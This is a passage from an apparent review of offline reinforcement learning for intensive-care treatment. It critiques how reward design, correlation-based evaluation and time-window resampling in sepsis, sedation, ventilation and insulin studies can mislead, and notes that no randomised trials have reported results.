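VentAI and DeepVent recommended different PEEP settings, but they differed in their algorithms, descriptions of the patient and rewards, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference. A more direct test is to train several policies on the same records, with the same algorithm and treatment options, and change only the reward. Any consistent difference between the policies must then come from the reward.

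Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same reward give somewhat different policies, and experiments need several runs per reward to tell a real difference from chance. The same algorithm settings can also have different effects with different rewards. For example, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of rare actions, and lowering them by one point matters a lot when returns range from −1 to +1 but hardly at all when they range from −100 to +100.

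Training policies on the same records with different rewards shows how the reward affects a policy's choices, but not which policy would be better for patients, because the records are confounded. Researchers also cannot compare each policy's score on its own reward, since 0.7 on a pain scale and 0.7 on a survival scale measure different things. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* calls such comparisons "ill-posed". Scoring every policy on one shared outcome puts the scores in the same units, but it favours any policy trained on that outcome or on something close to it.

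### Seven sepsis rewards

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, tried to solve the problem by converting every return into a death rate. They used MIMIC-III records of 14,012 sepsis patients, 14.5% of whom died, and trained policies for fluids and vasopressors with seven rewards. Each reward scored changes in certain measurements, using weights inferred from clinicians' decisions, and none included death itself.

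| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and a shorter version of it | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All of them | 12.2% |

Estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy was 14.5%. To get these figures, Yu and Huang sorted patients' conditions into 300 clusters, estimated Q-values for the recorded treatments, and calculated what share of the cases at each Q-value came from patients who died. They then estimated each policy's return and took the share at the matching Q-value as its estimated mortality.

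The curve describes patients under clinicians' care. High Q-values go with few deaths partly because healthier patients have higher Q-values, and a policy with a higher estimated return does not change how sick patients were to begin with. Some of the results are also odd. The policy for blood oxygen and clotting time had a slightly higher return than the SOFA policy but also a higher estimated mortality, even though mortality falls as returns rise on the published curve. Blood pressure and lactate gave the worst result on their own, yet adding them to blood oxygen and clotting time cut estimated mortality by 3.4 percentage points. The mortality estimates range from 11.3% to 17.2%, which is good evidence that a policy's score depends heavily on the reward, but they don't reliably show how many patients would die.

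### Sedation with and without a penalty for death

In January 2026, Romero-Hernández and Camara posted a study with a simpler design, comparing two policies whose rewards differed only in whether they included death. According to their review, no earlier study of reinforcement learning for sedation had included survival in its reward. They suspected that a policy trained only to reduce reported pain might favour drugs linked to death after discharge. Deep sedation also stops patients from reporting pain, so a low pain score does not always mean the patient is comfortable.

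The study used 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV, about seven times as many as the largest earlier study of sedation. Every hour, the policies chose doses for four groups of drugs, eight drugs in all: opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The researchers converted doses within each group to a common unit, such as the equivalent amount of oral morphine for opioids. A neural network summarised each patient's history for both policies. Its training included predicting death, so even the pain-only policy used a summary that reflected the patient's risk of dying.

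In hour t of a stay lasting T hours, the reward is

r = −w₁ × (1/T) × (pain in hour t / maximum pain) − w₂ × D

D is 1 in the last hour if the patient died at any time up to 30 days after discharge, and 0 otherwise. The pain-only policy has w₂ = 0, and the joint policy has w₂ = 10 × w₁. With w₁ at 1, a pain level of 4 out of 10 reported throughout the stay lowers the total reward by 0.4, regardless of the stay's length. Under the joint policy, a death lowers it by 10.

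That 10-to-1 ratio does not account for discounting, which the study set at 0.99 per hour. Discounted to the start of a ten-day stay, the penalty for death is only 0.91, compared with 0.38 for maximum pain throughout. In stays longer than about 15 days, the penalty for constant maximum pain exceeds the penalty for death. Most intensive-care stays are much shorter, but the patients who stay longest are often among the sickest. The researchers also appear to have chosen the ratio by how well the networks fitted the validation data, so it does not represent a clinical judgement about how to weigh pain relief against survival.

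Both policies had to stay near clinicians' doses. The training rescaled the estimated values before weighing them against this requirement, so the requirement was about equally strict under both rewards. Differences between the policies are therefore easier to attribute to the reward than in most such comparisons.

For each test patient, Romero-Hernández and Camara calculated an agreement score, which is 1 minus the average gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, with each gap divided by the largest recorded dose of that drug. They correlated this score with outcomes but did not estimate how many patients would live under either policy.

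| Policy | Correlation of agreement with mortality | Correlation of agreement with cumulative pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain only | +0.119 | Negative |
| Pain and death | −0.316 | Negative, and stronger |

Patients reported less pain when their doses resembled those of either the pain-only policy or the joint policy, though the paper shows these correlations only in a chart. Patients died more often when their doses resembled the pain-only policy's and less often when their doses resembled the joint policy's.

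The abstract of the January version gave no figures and said that the pain-only policy's actions were correlated with mortality. The latest version, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), states more precisely that clinicians' agreement with that policy was correlated with mortality. It also traces the difference between the two policies to patients with many existing illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy chose aggressive treatment, mostly with opioids, while the joint policy limited opioids and relied more on continuous propofol.

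### Why agreement is weak evidence of safety

A correlation of −0.316 is hard to interpret, but it is stronger than it looks, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot normally reach −1. If 15% of patients died, for example, the limit would be about −0.62.

Suppose clinicians give higher doses to patients with many other illnesses, and the dose has no effect on who dies. One useless policy always recommends 10% of the maximum dose, and another always recommends 50%.

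| Patients | Dose given | Deaths | Agreement with "always 10%" | Agreement with "always 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with few other illnesses | 10% of maximum | 40 (5%) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 200 with many other illnesses | 50% of maximum | 60 (30%) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Agreement with the low-dose policy correlates with death at −0.33, and agreement with the high-dose policy at +0.33. These correlations make the low-dose policy look protective and the high-dose policy look harmful, although neither policy could change any outcome.

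This explanation fits the study's finding that the pain-only policy's doses resembled those clinicians gave to patients with many existing illnesses. The policy therefore agreed most with the treatment of people who were already likely to die. Propofol accounted for most of the joint policy's link with survival. Because propofol can lower blood pressure, clinicians may avoid it in their most unstable patients, and that alone would make it look safe. Earlier studies cited in the paper found shorter ventilation or shorter stays with balanced use of opioids and propofol, so a real benefit is plausible, but those studies did not test this policy.

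The pain results are another reason for doubt. The joint policy, trained to prevent deaths as well as reduce pain, had a stronger association with low pain than the policy trained only to reduce pain, even though the pain-only policy should reduce pain at least as well. The joint policy may have learned better, or it may have agreed more with the treatment of healthier patients, who report less pain and die less often.

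The mortality comparison also favours the joint policy because its training raised the value of doses that were associated with survival. We should therefore expect some association between those doses and survival among similar test patients, whether or not the doses caused it. The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling test cases 1,000 times, but this does not show how much the policies would change if the training were repeated. They call their results preliminary and observational, and plan to add causal methods and data from more hospitals.

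This has the same problem as the U-shaped mortality chart. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues took low mortality among patients whose doses matched their sepsis policy's recommendations as a sign that the policy was valid. Gottesman and colleagues showed that a useless policy can produce the same pattern.

Adjusting for severity makes the comparison fairer. In *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding, patients whose feeding differed more from the policy's recommendations had higher mortality, even after adjustment for age and other characteristics. Deviation from a random policy showed no such link. This is better evidence than an unadjusted correlation, though *DeepEN* does not claim that the deviation caused the deaths. A random policy is also a weak comparison because it ignores the patient's condition. Deviation from a policy that imitates the average clinician might predict death too, since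 clinicians often depart from their usual practice when they notice something worrying that is missing from the records.

### Ventilator-free days compared with mortality

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that mortality is a poor measure of ventilation because it depends so much on the underlying disease. Their data covered 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation, drawn from three public databases in the United States and Europe. The policy chose six ventilator settings every hour.

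Their reward has three parts:

r = (weighted share of measurements in the safe range) − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / maximum days)

The −1 penalizes each hour on the ventilator. Unusually, the learner receives the reward for ventilator-free days at every hour of the episode. Yousuf and colleagues had also tried giving it once at the end, but a large weight then made the safe ranges irrelevant, and a small one had little influence on early decisions.

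To compare rewards, they averaged the Q-value over each recorded episode and correlated it with the average safe-range score and the episode's length. The algorithm was the same in every row.

| Reward | Correlation with safe-range score | Correlation with episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Mortality only | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Mortality and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

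The difference between 0.37 and −0.04 is weaker evidence for the winning reward than it seems, because that reward includes the safe-range score used to calculate the correlation. Q-values trained to predict this score should correlate with it more than Q-values trained on death alone. The paper reports a similar correlation for safe ranges without any final reward, so ventilator-free days did not produce the 0.37. The three rewards give almost the same results on episode length, which is the study's stated primary objective.

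The last row is more informative. Its learner was also rewarded for keeping measurements in safe ranges, but the mortality reward of ±100 overwhelmed that reward. Episodes averaged roughly 100 hours, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the difference between survival and death at the end is worth 74 points at the start. Keeping another tenth of the measurements in range throughout is worth about 6 points. If the mortality reward were ±10, the two would be worth about 7 and 6 points. The experiment therefore shows only that a mortality reward this large hides the safe-range goal, not that mortality should be left out of the reward.

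Oxygen enters the score three times and has half the total weight. A recovering patient with a saturation of 98% and a similarly high oxygen pressure scores zero on all three, because the upper limits of the safe ranges are 96% and 80 mmHg. A patient with a dangerously low mean blood pressure of 50 mmHg loses only a twelfth of the total score. The upper limits make sense as a warning against giving too much oxygen, but the score does not account for how much oxygen the patient is receiving.

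Rewarding ventilator-free days every hour can also favor keeping patients on the ventilator longer. When every measurement is in range, the safe-range score and the hourly penalty cancel out, leaving only the ventilator-free-day reward. With a 28-day maximum and the study's discount factor, this reward totals about 21 × w for a patient who leaves the ventilator after one day and 61 × w for one who leaves after a week. For stable patients in the first week, the extra hours outweigh the fall in the hourly reward, although Yousuf and colleagues say the problem does not arise because the reward falls to zero as the episode nears the maximum.

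This reward also does not put death clearly below survival. For patients who die within the period, Yousuf and colleagues count the days between leaving the ventilator and dying, instead of assigning the usual zero. They chose this version to separate such deaths from deaths on the ventilator. As a result, a patient who leaves the ventilator on day 8 and dies on day 25 gets 17 days, the same as a patient who spends 11 days on the ventilator and survives.

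### Keeping mortality for checking the reward

*medR*, posted in February 2026, removes death from the training reward. Large language models write candidate rewards as code. These rewards depend on how close a patient's measurements are to healthy values, how recent the measurements are and how much treatment the patient receives. The researchers then use mortality to help choose among the candidates, because they consider it the right test of a reward but too noisy to use as a training signal.

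They tested the idea on sepsis, ventilation and continuous dialysis, changing the reward while keeping the algorithm the same within each task. Weighted importance sampling gave these scores, in which higher is better:

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' policy) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Death only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Hand-written physiology | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
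| Hand-written physiology and death | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| *medR*, with code by GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

The reward based only on death produced the worst of the trained policies for sepsis and ventilation. For dialysis, its policy scored almost the same as the one trained with *medR*, with confidence intervals from about −52 to −17 for both. The dialysis intervals are too wide to distinguish any of the rewards.

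These scores come from a further reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for the evaluation, and they do not measure deaths. None of the policies was trained on this reward, which is a sensible precaution. But if it gives credit for stable measurements and low doses, as *medR* does, it will favour *medR* over a policy trained on survival. The sepsis results suggest that it tracks something other than death. The paper criticises the hand-written physiological reward for correlating poorly with mortality, but the policy trained on that reward scored nearly as well as *medR*'s.

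A second measure was how often a policy matched clinicians' treatment of patients who survived. For sepsis, the match was 27.7% with *medR* and 25.4% with the death-only reward. Survivors tend to need less treatment, so this measure also favours a reward that penalises high doses. A policy that copied clinicians exactly would score 100%.

Mortality influences the choice of reward less than the paper's description suggests. The check correlates each candidate reward with a score that adds 1 for survival to the share of hours in which the SOFA score stays near its starting value. This share is described as a way to catch increases in SOFA, but the printed formula also penalizes decreases. A survivor whose SOFA quickly falls from 12 to 4 therefore scores about 1, the same as a patient who stays at 12 and then dies. The paper's sample sepsis reward also includes SOFA, so part of its correlation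 with the score comes from that overlap.

That sample shows how a reward that omits death can go wrong. It uses potential-based shaping without an outcome reward, so the total reward depends only on the first and last states and the penalties for treatment. The value of a healthy state halves every 48 hours and shrinks further with discounting. By the end of a 72-hour record, the difference between the worst and best possible condition changes the total by at most 0.17. Under the formula in the paper's prompt, three hours of the lowest dose of one drug subtract 0.19. Software that followed this reward exactly would therefore have almost no incentive to treat anyone at the start of the record. The offline algorithm probably prevents this result by keeping the policy near clinicians' choices.

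### Rewards learned from discharge summaries

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives* uses graded outcomes instead of choosing between death and physiology. A language model scored each sepsis patient's hospital stay in MIMIC-IV from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summary. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, 3 is for survival with severe lasting harm, and 5 is for a good recovery. On 150 summaries, the model's scores agreed with clinicians' scores about as closely as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another.

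The researchers then trained a reward so that stays with higher scores had higher returns. If the returns of two stays are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With returns of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards for individual time steps until these probabilities fit the scores. It gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in score and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment.

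They trained one policy on this reward and others on three common rewards, using the same algorithm and settings. They then measured how outcomes varied with the distance between the recorded doses and each policy's recommendations, adjusting for age, initial severity and several other factors. For the new policy, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with 1.6 times the odds of death. The figure was almost the same for policies trained on death alone or on death with SOFA and lactate. Closer agreement with the new policy was more strongly associated with days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than agreement with the other policies. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

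These recovery measures overlap with the scoring instructions. The researchers prompted the language model to consider vasopressors, organ support, dialysis and discharge destination, then judged policies partly on organ support and discharge destination. When they shuffled the scores at random, the learned reward's correlations with outcomes nearly vanished. This shows that the summaries contain information about outcomes, but not that the policy's doses would improve them.

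The result for the amount of treatment is almost automatic. If a policy usually recommends low doses, any high dose a patient receives will be far from its recommendation. A policy that always recommended a dose of zero would have the strongest possible link between distance and dose.

When deaths are graded, the reward also gives the policy credit for turning a quick death into a slow one. A sudden death that better care might have prevented scores 1, and a prolonged death that doctors could not have avoided scores 2. The grading is still a reasonable way to review the quality of care.

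### Whether the findings conflict

The sedation and ventilation studies seem to disagree about mortality, but they tested different changes. Romero-Hernández and Camara compared pain alone with pain and death, and never trained a policy on death alone. Yousuf and colleagues mainly compared death with ventilator-free days, which themselves depend partly on survival. An invented choice between three treatments shows how both could be right:

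| Treatment | Survival | Average pain, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 0.8 |
| Y | 90% | 0.3 |
| Z | 85% | 0.1 |

Z scores highest under a pain-only reward, but it leads to five more deaths per 100 patients. Under a death-only reward, Z scores lowest and X and Y tie, so using that reward may leave patients in needless pain. If the reward subtracts both pain and a penalty for death, Y scores highest whenever the penalty is above 4.

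Y scores higher than X on average even with a huge penalty for death, but a larger penalty makes this harder to detect because chance differences in deaths hide the difference in pain. With a penalty of 10, and ignoring other variation, researchers would need roughly 600 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting that Y scores higher. With a penalty of 1,000, they would need nearly 6 million. More data can solve this problem, but it can't correct a reward that leaves death out, because leaving it out changes which treatment scores best.

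This is another reason to doubt that the joint sedation policy controlled pain better. In its reward, death had nearly six times the weight of the largest possible difference in pain over 100 hours. In the ventilation study, death had only 1.2 times the weight of the largest possible difference in safe ranges, and it still dominated the Q-values. If the sedation researchers had correlated their Q-values with pain in the same way, they might have found the same thing.

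Researchers disagree about which deaths the reward should count. *medR* used death before leaving intensive care for its mortality-based rewards, arguing that software should be penalised only for outcomes it can control. Penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge might train it to avoid stabilising patients and sending them home. Romero-Hernández and Camara counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge because sedation may do harm that appears only later. *medR*'s rule would not penalise a drug that relieved pain in intensive care but killed patients two weeks after they left.

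## Simulated patients and errors of timing

A simulator is a program that calculates how an invented patient responds to each treatment. It lets researchers see what a policy does instead of estimating it from past records. They generate records with the simulator, train a policy on them and estimate the policy's value by off-policy evaluation. Then they run the policy on new simulated patients and compare the result with the estimate.

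This comparison shows whether the scoring method works in the simulator, but a policy that does well there may still fail in a hospital if the simulated physiology is wrong. For example, if a simulator left out the damage oxygen can do to the lungs, a policy of giving every patient pure oxygen could do very well in it, and an accurate estimator would give that policy a high score.

Simulators fitted to patient records can also inherit confounding. In the earlier oxygen-flow example, a simulator fitted without data on severity would make low flow look better for everyone. Simulators based on known physiology avoid this, but they cover few conditions.

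Simulated patients also need to vary. DTR-Bench, which Luo (2025) describes in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, simulates chemotherapy (with and without radiotherapy), sepsis treatment and insulin dosing. It can add noise, missing data and differences in how patients respond to drugs. Common algorithms performed inconsistently under these variations, so success with one set of simulated patients is weak evidence of success with another.

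### How a state can contain the effect of its own dose

Researchers usually group measurements and doses into fixed time windows before training. The timeline below shows four hours of care for an invented patient with sepsis.

| | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 55 | 55 | 75 | 75 |
| Vasopressor | None | None (started at 9:30) | Running | Running |

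Suppose a doctor starts a drug at 9:30 because the patient's blood pressure is 55. If researchers average the pressure from 8:00 to noon and pair it with the dose from the same window, the doctor appears to have treated a patient with a pressure of 65. The average includes the rise that the drug caused, which the doctor could not have known at 9:30. Tang and colleagues examine this kind of temporal misalignment in *Off by a beat* (2026).

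An error of timing can reverse a recommendation. Suppose 200 patients start the window with a pressure of 55 and clinicians treat a random half, so there is no confounding by indication.

| Patients | Average pressure in the window | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 80 treated, and the drug works | 65 | 8 (10%) |
| 20 treated, and the drug fails | 55 | 12 (60%) |
| 100 untreated | 55 | 40 (40%) |

The drug cuts mortality from 40% to 20%. But the only treated patients with an average pressure of 55 are those for whom it failed, and 60% of them died. Software trained on these averages would therefore recommend withholding the drug at 55.

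Testing the policy on data with the same fault would not reveal the error. In those data, mortality would be 40% without the drug among the 120 patients recorded at 55, and 10% with the drug among the 80 recorded at 65. The policy's estimated mortality would be 28%, slightly better than the clinicians' 30%. But all 200 patients have a pressure of 55 when the decision is made, so the policy would treat none of them, and 40% would die.

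### The opposite error

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) take the measurements for each state from the window before the dose, which keeps the dose's effect out of the state. But in the timeline, the state would then come from 4:00 to 8:00, before the doctor saw the low pressure. The readings of 55 would count as a result of the drug, so the drug would appear to have lowered the pressure.

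Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often grouping data into time windows reverses the apparent order of cause and effect. They used MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 patients on insulin infusions and found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later. In another 2,049 cases, staff lowered or stopped the insulin after a low reading, typically within eight minutes. Grouping the data reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and wider windows reversed it more often.

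If staff respond 14 minutes after a reading taken at a random moment, the reading and the response fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time.

### What an average leaves out

Averaging also discards information that clinicians used. A glucose level that falls from 9 to 3 mmol/L has the same average as one that stays at 6, although 3 is dangerously low and 6 is normal.

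In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) simulated a spring-like system in which actions were more likely when recent readings were low. They averaged the readings over windows of different widths but kept the exact time of every action. With the two widest windows, the fitted model learned the opposite of the action's true effect on one part of the system. The bias disappeared when the actions did not depend on the readings, so it was a form of confounding. A model that used the original times recovered the correct effect.

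In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) proved that merging different patient histories can make a policy's value impossible to determine, however many records there are. Their proof covers a single decision. To determine the value when the data combine several histories into one record, the importance weight for each action must be the same for all of those histories. A policy that uses only the average would meet this condition if clinicians had also treated those patients alike.

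Suppose 100 patients have an average glucose of 6. Glucose is steady in half of them and falling in the other half. Clinicians continue insulin in 90% of the patients with steady glucose and 10% of those with falling glucose. Continuing insulin harms 2% of the first group and 60% of the second. Of the 50 patients who continue insulin, about four (7.8%) are harmed. A policy that continued insulin for everyone would harm 31%.

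Time windows can also hide when a treatment stopped. *Sequential Regressions for Continuous-Time Causal Inference with Treatment-Assigned-At-Visit Interventions* (2026) reports simulations in which the last window ran from month 6 to month 12. A patient who stopped treatment in month 8 still counted as treated for the full year. When the treatment helped, a standard method for sequential treatments therefore overestimated the risk under continuous treatment. The method had little or no bias when assessments came at regular times or the treatment had no effect. The same mistake could occur in intensive care if a vasopressor ran for one hour of a four-hour window.

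### A trial on simulated patients

To see how much harm such windows do, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They trained policies on 18 virtual patients, used six to decide when to stop training and tested the policies on another six. A competent but deliberately imperfect simulated clinician adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

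Frost and colleagues prepared four versions of the resulting records and trained each of three algorithms 50 times on each version. One algorithm imitated the simulated clinician. The other two, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, were designed to improve on the clinician while staying close to the recorded actions.

| Training records | Performance on simulated patients | Score from the records |
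|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Both Q-learning methods beat the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| A decision every ten minutes | Only implicit Q-learning improved, modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No improvement | Much too high |
| Four-hour windows | All policies did worse than the simulated clinician | Much too high |

Policies trained on four-hour windows performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original times. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on the windowed records overestimated the policies' returns by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

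The results were similar in a simpler test, in which software had to cross a grid and reach a goal without falling into lava. Each decision applied for a varying number of moves, and the researchers removed every second time step from the records.

Frost and colleagues suggest three explanations, but did not test them separately:

- Grouping creates sequences of events that never happened, such as insulin appearing to cause the high glucose that prompted it.
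- A policy trained on ten-minute decisions expects to correct a dose soon. If its next chance comes two hours later, a dose meant for ten minutes runs too long.
- Dividing a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions creates more opportunities for error. Each error can lead to an unfamiliar state, where further errors are more likely.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm of four-hour windows. It tested the policies with decisions every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, so those trained on four-hour windows never ran at that interval. Some of the loss could come from this mismatch rather than from distorted records. Frost and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated clinician's timing did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians often act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The loss may therefore differ in size for sepsis or ventilation.

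The failure of the scores is a broader concern because, of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals and 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records. They had released the work as a preprint in February 2026, originally titled *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*. The preprint and the November journal article report the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

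### One, two, four or eight hours

Sun and Tang compared window sizes on real sepsis records. Of the 13 earlier studies they list, 11 used four-hour windows, and one of those also used one-hour windows. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used 24-hour steps and acknowledges that these may miss rapid deterioration.

Policies with four window sizes were trained on 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III, and their recommended doses were then translated so that every policy could be tested on records with any window size. For example, a dose level chosen for four hours became the same level in each of the four hours. In the evaluation, survival scored 100 and death 0, without discounting, so a score of 95 means an estimated 95% survival. The clinicians' score was 94.09.

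| Policy's time step | Score on one-hour records | Effective sample size | Score on four-hour records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 48 | 94.87 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 | 47 | 94.87 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 | 26 | 94.92 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 | 50 | 94.37 | 144 |

Sun and Tang have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. The highest score in the table belongs to a four-hour policy and has the smallest effective sample size, 26 out of about 2,750 test patients. Only one confidence interval, for the two-hour policy on one-hour records, lies entirely above the clinicians' score, by 0.03 points. On four-hour records, the policies are almost indistinguishable.

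The ranking also depended on how the researchers estimated clinicians' choices during training. For the policies in the table, they estimated these choices by looking up similar patients. When they used a neural network instead, the eight-hour policy scored highest on one-hour records, although its effective sample size was only 16.

Shorter steps preserve more detail but make policies harder to score, because an 80-hour record contains 80 decisions at one-hour steps but only 20 at four-hour steps. Sun and Tang could not run their policies on patients, so the small differences they found do not contradict the large losses in the diabetes simulator, which scores computed from records had also failed to show.

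### What mistimed data could do to a predicted-mortality reward

No study appears to have tested how these timing errors affect a predicted-mortality reward, so what follows is inference. Frost and colleagues calculated rewards before grouping the data into windows, then summed them within each window, so the rewards stayed correct. Rewards from a mortality model that takes windowed measurements as input would not be protected from timing errors in this way.

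Suppose the patient in the timeline had a pressure of 75 before 8:00, and it stayed at 75 after the drug took effect. A model predicts a 20% risk of death at a pressure of 75, 30% at 65 and 40% at 55. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death.

| How researchers time the data | Risk before and after the drug | Reward for giving the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Readings just before and after the drug | 40%, 20% | +0.98 |
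| Measurements and dose from the same window | 30%, 20% | +0.54 |
| Measurements from the window before the dose | 20%, 30% | −0.54 |

When the measurements and dose come from the same window, the drug's estimated benefit is only about half what it should be, because the starting state already includes part of the improvement. Using measurements from the previous window instead attributes to the drug the fall in pressure that led the doctor to give it. A learner with a longer horizon would also count the later recovery, but without discounting, the fall and recovery cancel out and the drug appears to have had no effect.

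An outcome reward avoids this error because grouping measurements does not change whether the patient survived. But it does not correct mistimed states. The example with 200 patients used observed deaths, and the software still learned to withhold a helpful drug. With a predicted-mortality reward, the same timing error can distort both the state and the reward.

Potential-based shaping with an outcome reward would in theory cancel the errors in the predicted risks, but the states would still be mistimed. Researchers could measure the effect in a simulator by training one policy on risks calculated before grouping and another on risks calculated after grouping, then running both on the same patients.

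### Keeping the original times

Researchers can also avoid fixed windows. A semi-Markov decision process allows the time between decisions to vary and discounts rewards according to the time elapsed. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to past medical records in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. *Time After Time* (2025) extends causal estimation to policies that choose when to treat as well as what to give.

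Frost and Harris built Insulin4RL, their dataset of insulin decisions at glucose checks, for this kind of research. Each state lists up to 400 earlier events with their original times. This avoids averaging and the large timing errors that time windows create.

The state and the action may still overlap slightly. The action is any change in the insulin rate from five minutes before a glucose check to 30 minutes after it, or until five minutes before the next check if that comes sooner. If a nurse changed the rate four minutes before the recorded check, the new rate could appear both in the state, as the current infusion, and as the action the software has to choose. Allowing five minutes makes sense if staff sometimes record a reading after acting on it, and glucose would change little in that time. However, a change made 45 minutes after a check falls outside the window, so it may count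 as a decision to leave the rate alone.

The dataset also takes the timing of glucose checks as given. Clinicians may check more often when they are worried, so the gap between readings can reflect concerns missing from the records. A policy trained on these decisions learns how to respond to a reading, but not when to take the next one.

Frost and Harris trained the same algorithms both with the actual time gaps between decisions and with the gaps treated as equal. The resulting policies had different values under fitted Q-evaluation, and the policy from implicit Q-learning with the actual gaps had the highest.

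Insulin4RL also records survival at five points between one and 28 days, which researchers can use as an outcome reward. They would need a new discount factor. Frost and Harris used 0.999 per minute for a reward based on glucose. At that rate, a survival reward given at the end of a typical 28-hour episode would be discounted to 19% of its value when viewed from the start of the episode.

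## What clinicians and randomised trials add

Nearly all research on these policies uses past records or simulated patients. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, by Otten, Jagesar and colleagues (*Critical Care Medicine*, February 2024), was the first systematic review of the subject. They searched for studies up to March 2022, screened 1,033 articles, and included 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers. Thirty described prototypes or models, and six were validation studies. All 36 reported that their policies outperformed clinicians, but all relied on retrospective data and none showed that patients did better. Otten and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in every article, mainly because of how researchers had evaluated the policies.

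Such uniform success is suspicious in a specialty where most trials find no benefit. It is easier to explain if the scoring methods favour learned policies and researchers seldom publish negative results.

Newer work has the same limitation. VentPilot was associated with more ventilator-free days in past records, and *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (August 2026) is also retrospective. No randomised trial of a reinforcement-learning policy for drug doses or ventilation in intensive care appears to have reported results by December 2026.

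The AI Clinician's developers planned to run the software at the bedside in four London units to prepare for a large randomised trial, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*. The study was due to finish in June 2023. Another copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, dates from February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. No results appear to have followed.

Trials of other bedside software show that such tests are possible. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review of AI tools in general, found six studies of 40 to 2,536 patients each. Three were randomised, and three of the six reported better outcomes. In another randomised trial, Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024) tested ventilator advice from a model of the patient's physiology rather than from reinforcement learning.

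### How much advice changes a prescription

A policy affects patients only to the extent that doctors act on it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how the AI Clinician's recommendations changed the prescriptions of 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. Some cases showed only the patient's data. Others also showed the doses that doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patient with and without the extra information.

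| Information added | Average change in fluid (mL/hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg/minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the changes in the two AI rows were statistically significant. These changes include movement in either direction, so they show that the advice influenced doctors but not how often doctors followed it.

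The explanation made no measurable difference. It listed the five measurements on which the patient most closely matched the average patient in their software-assigned group. That may help a doctor judge whether the patient belongs in the group, but it gives no reason to think the dose is right for the group. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

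Doctors in training rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, and senior doctors rated theirs at 2.16. The advice still changed their prescriptions, and their attitudes to AI did not predict how close the final dose was to the recommended one. Bad advice may therefore influence sceptical staff too.

### Dangerous advice in a simulated unit

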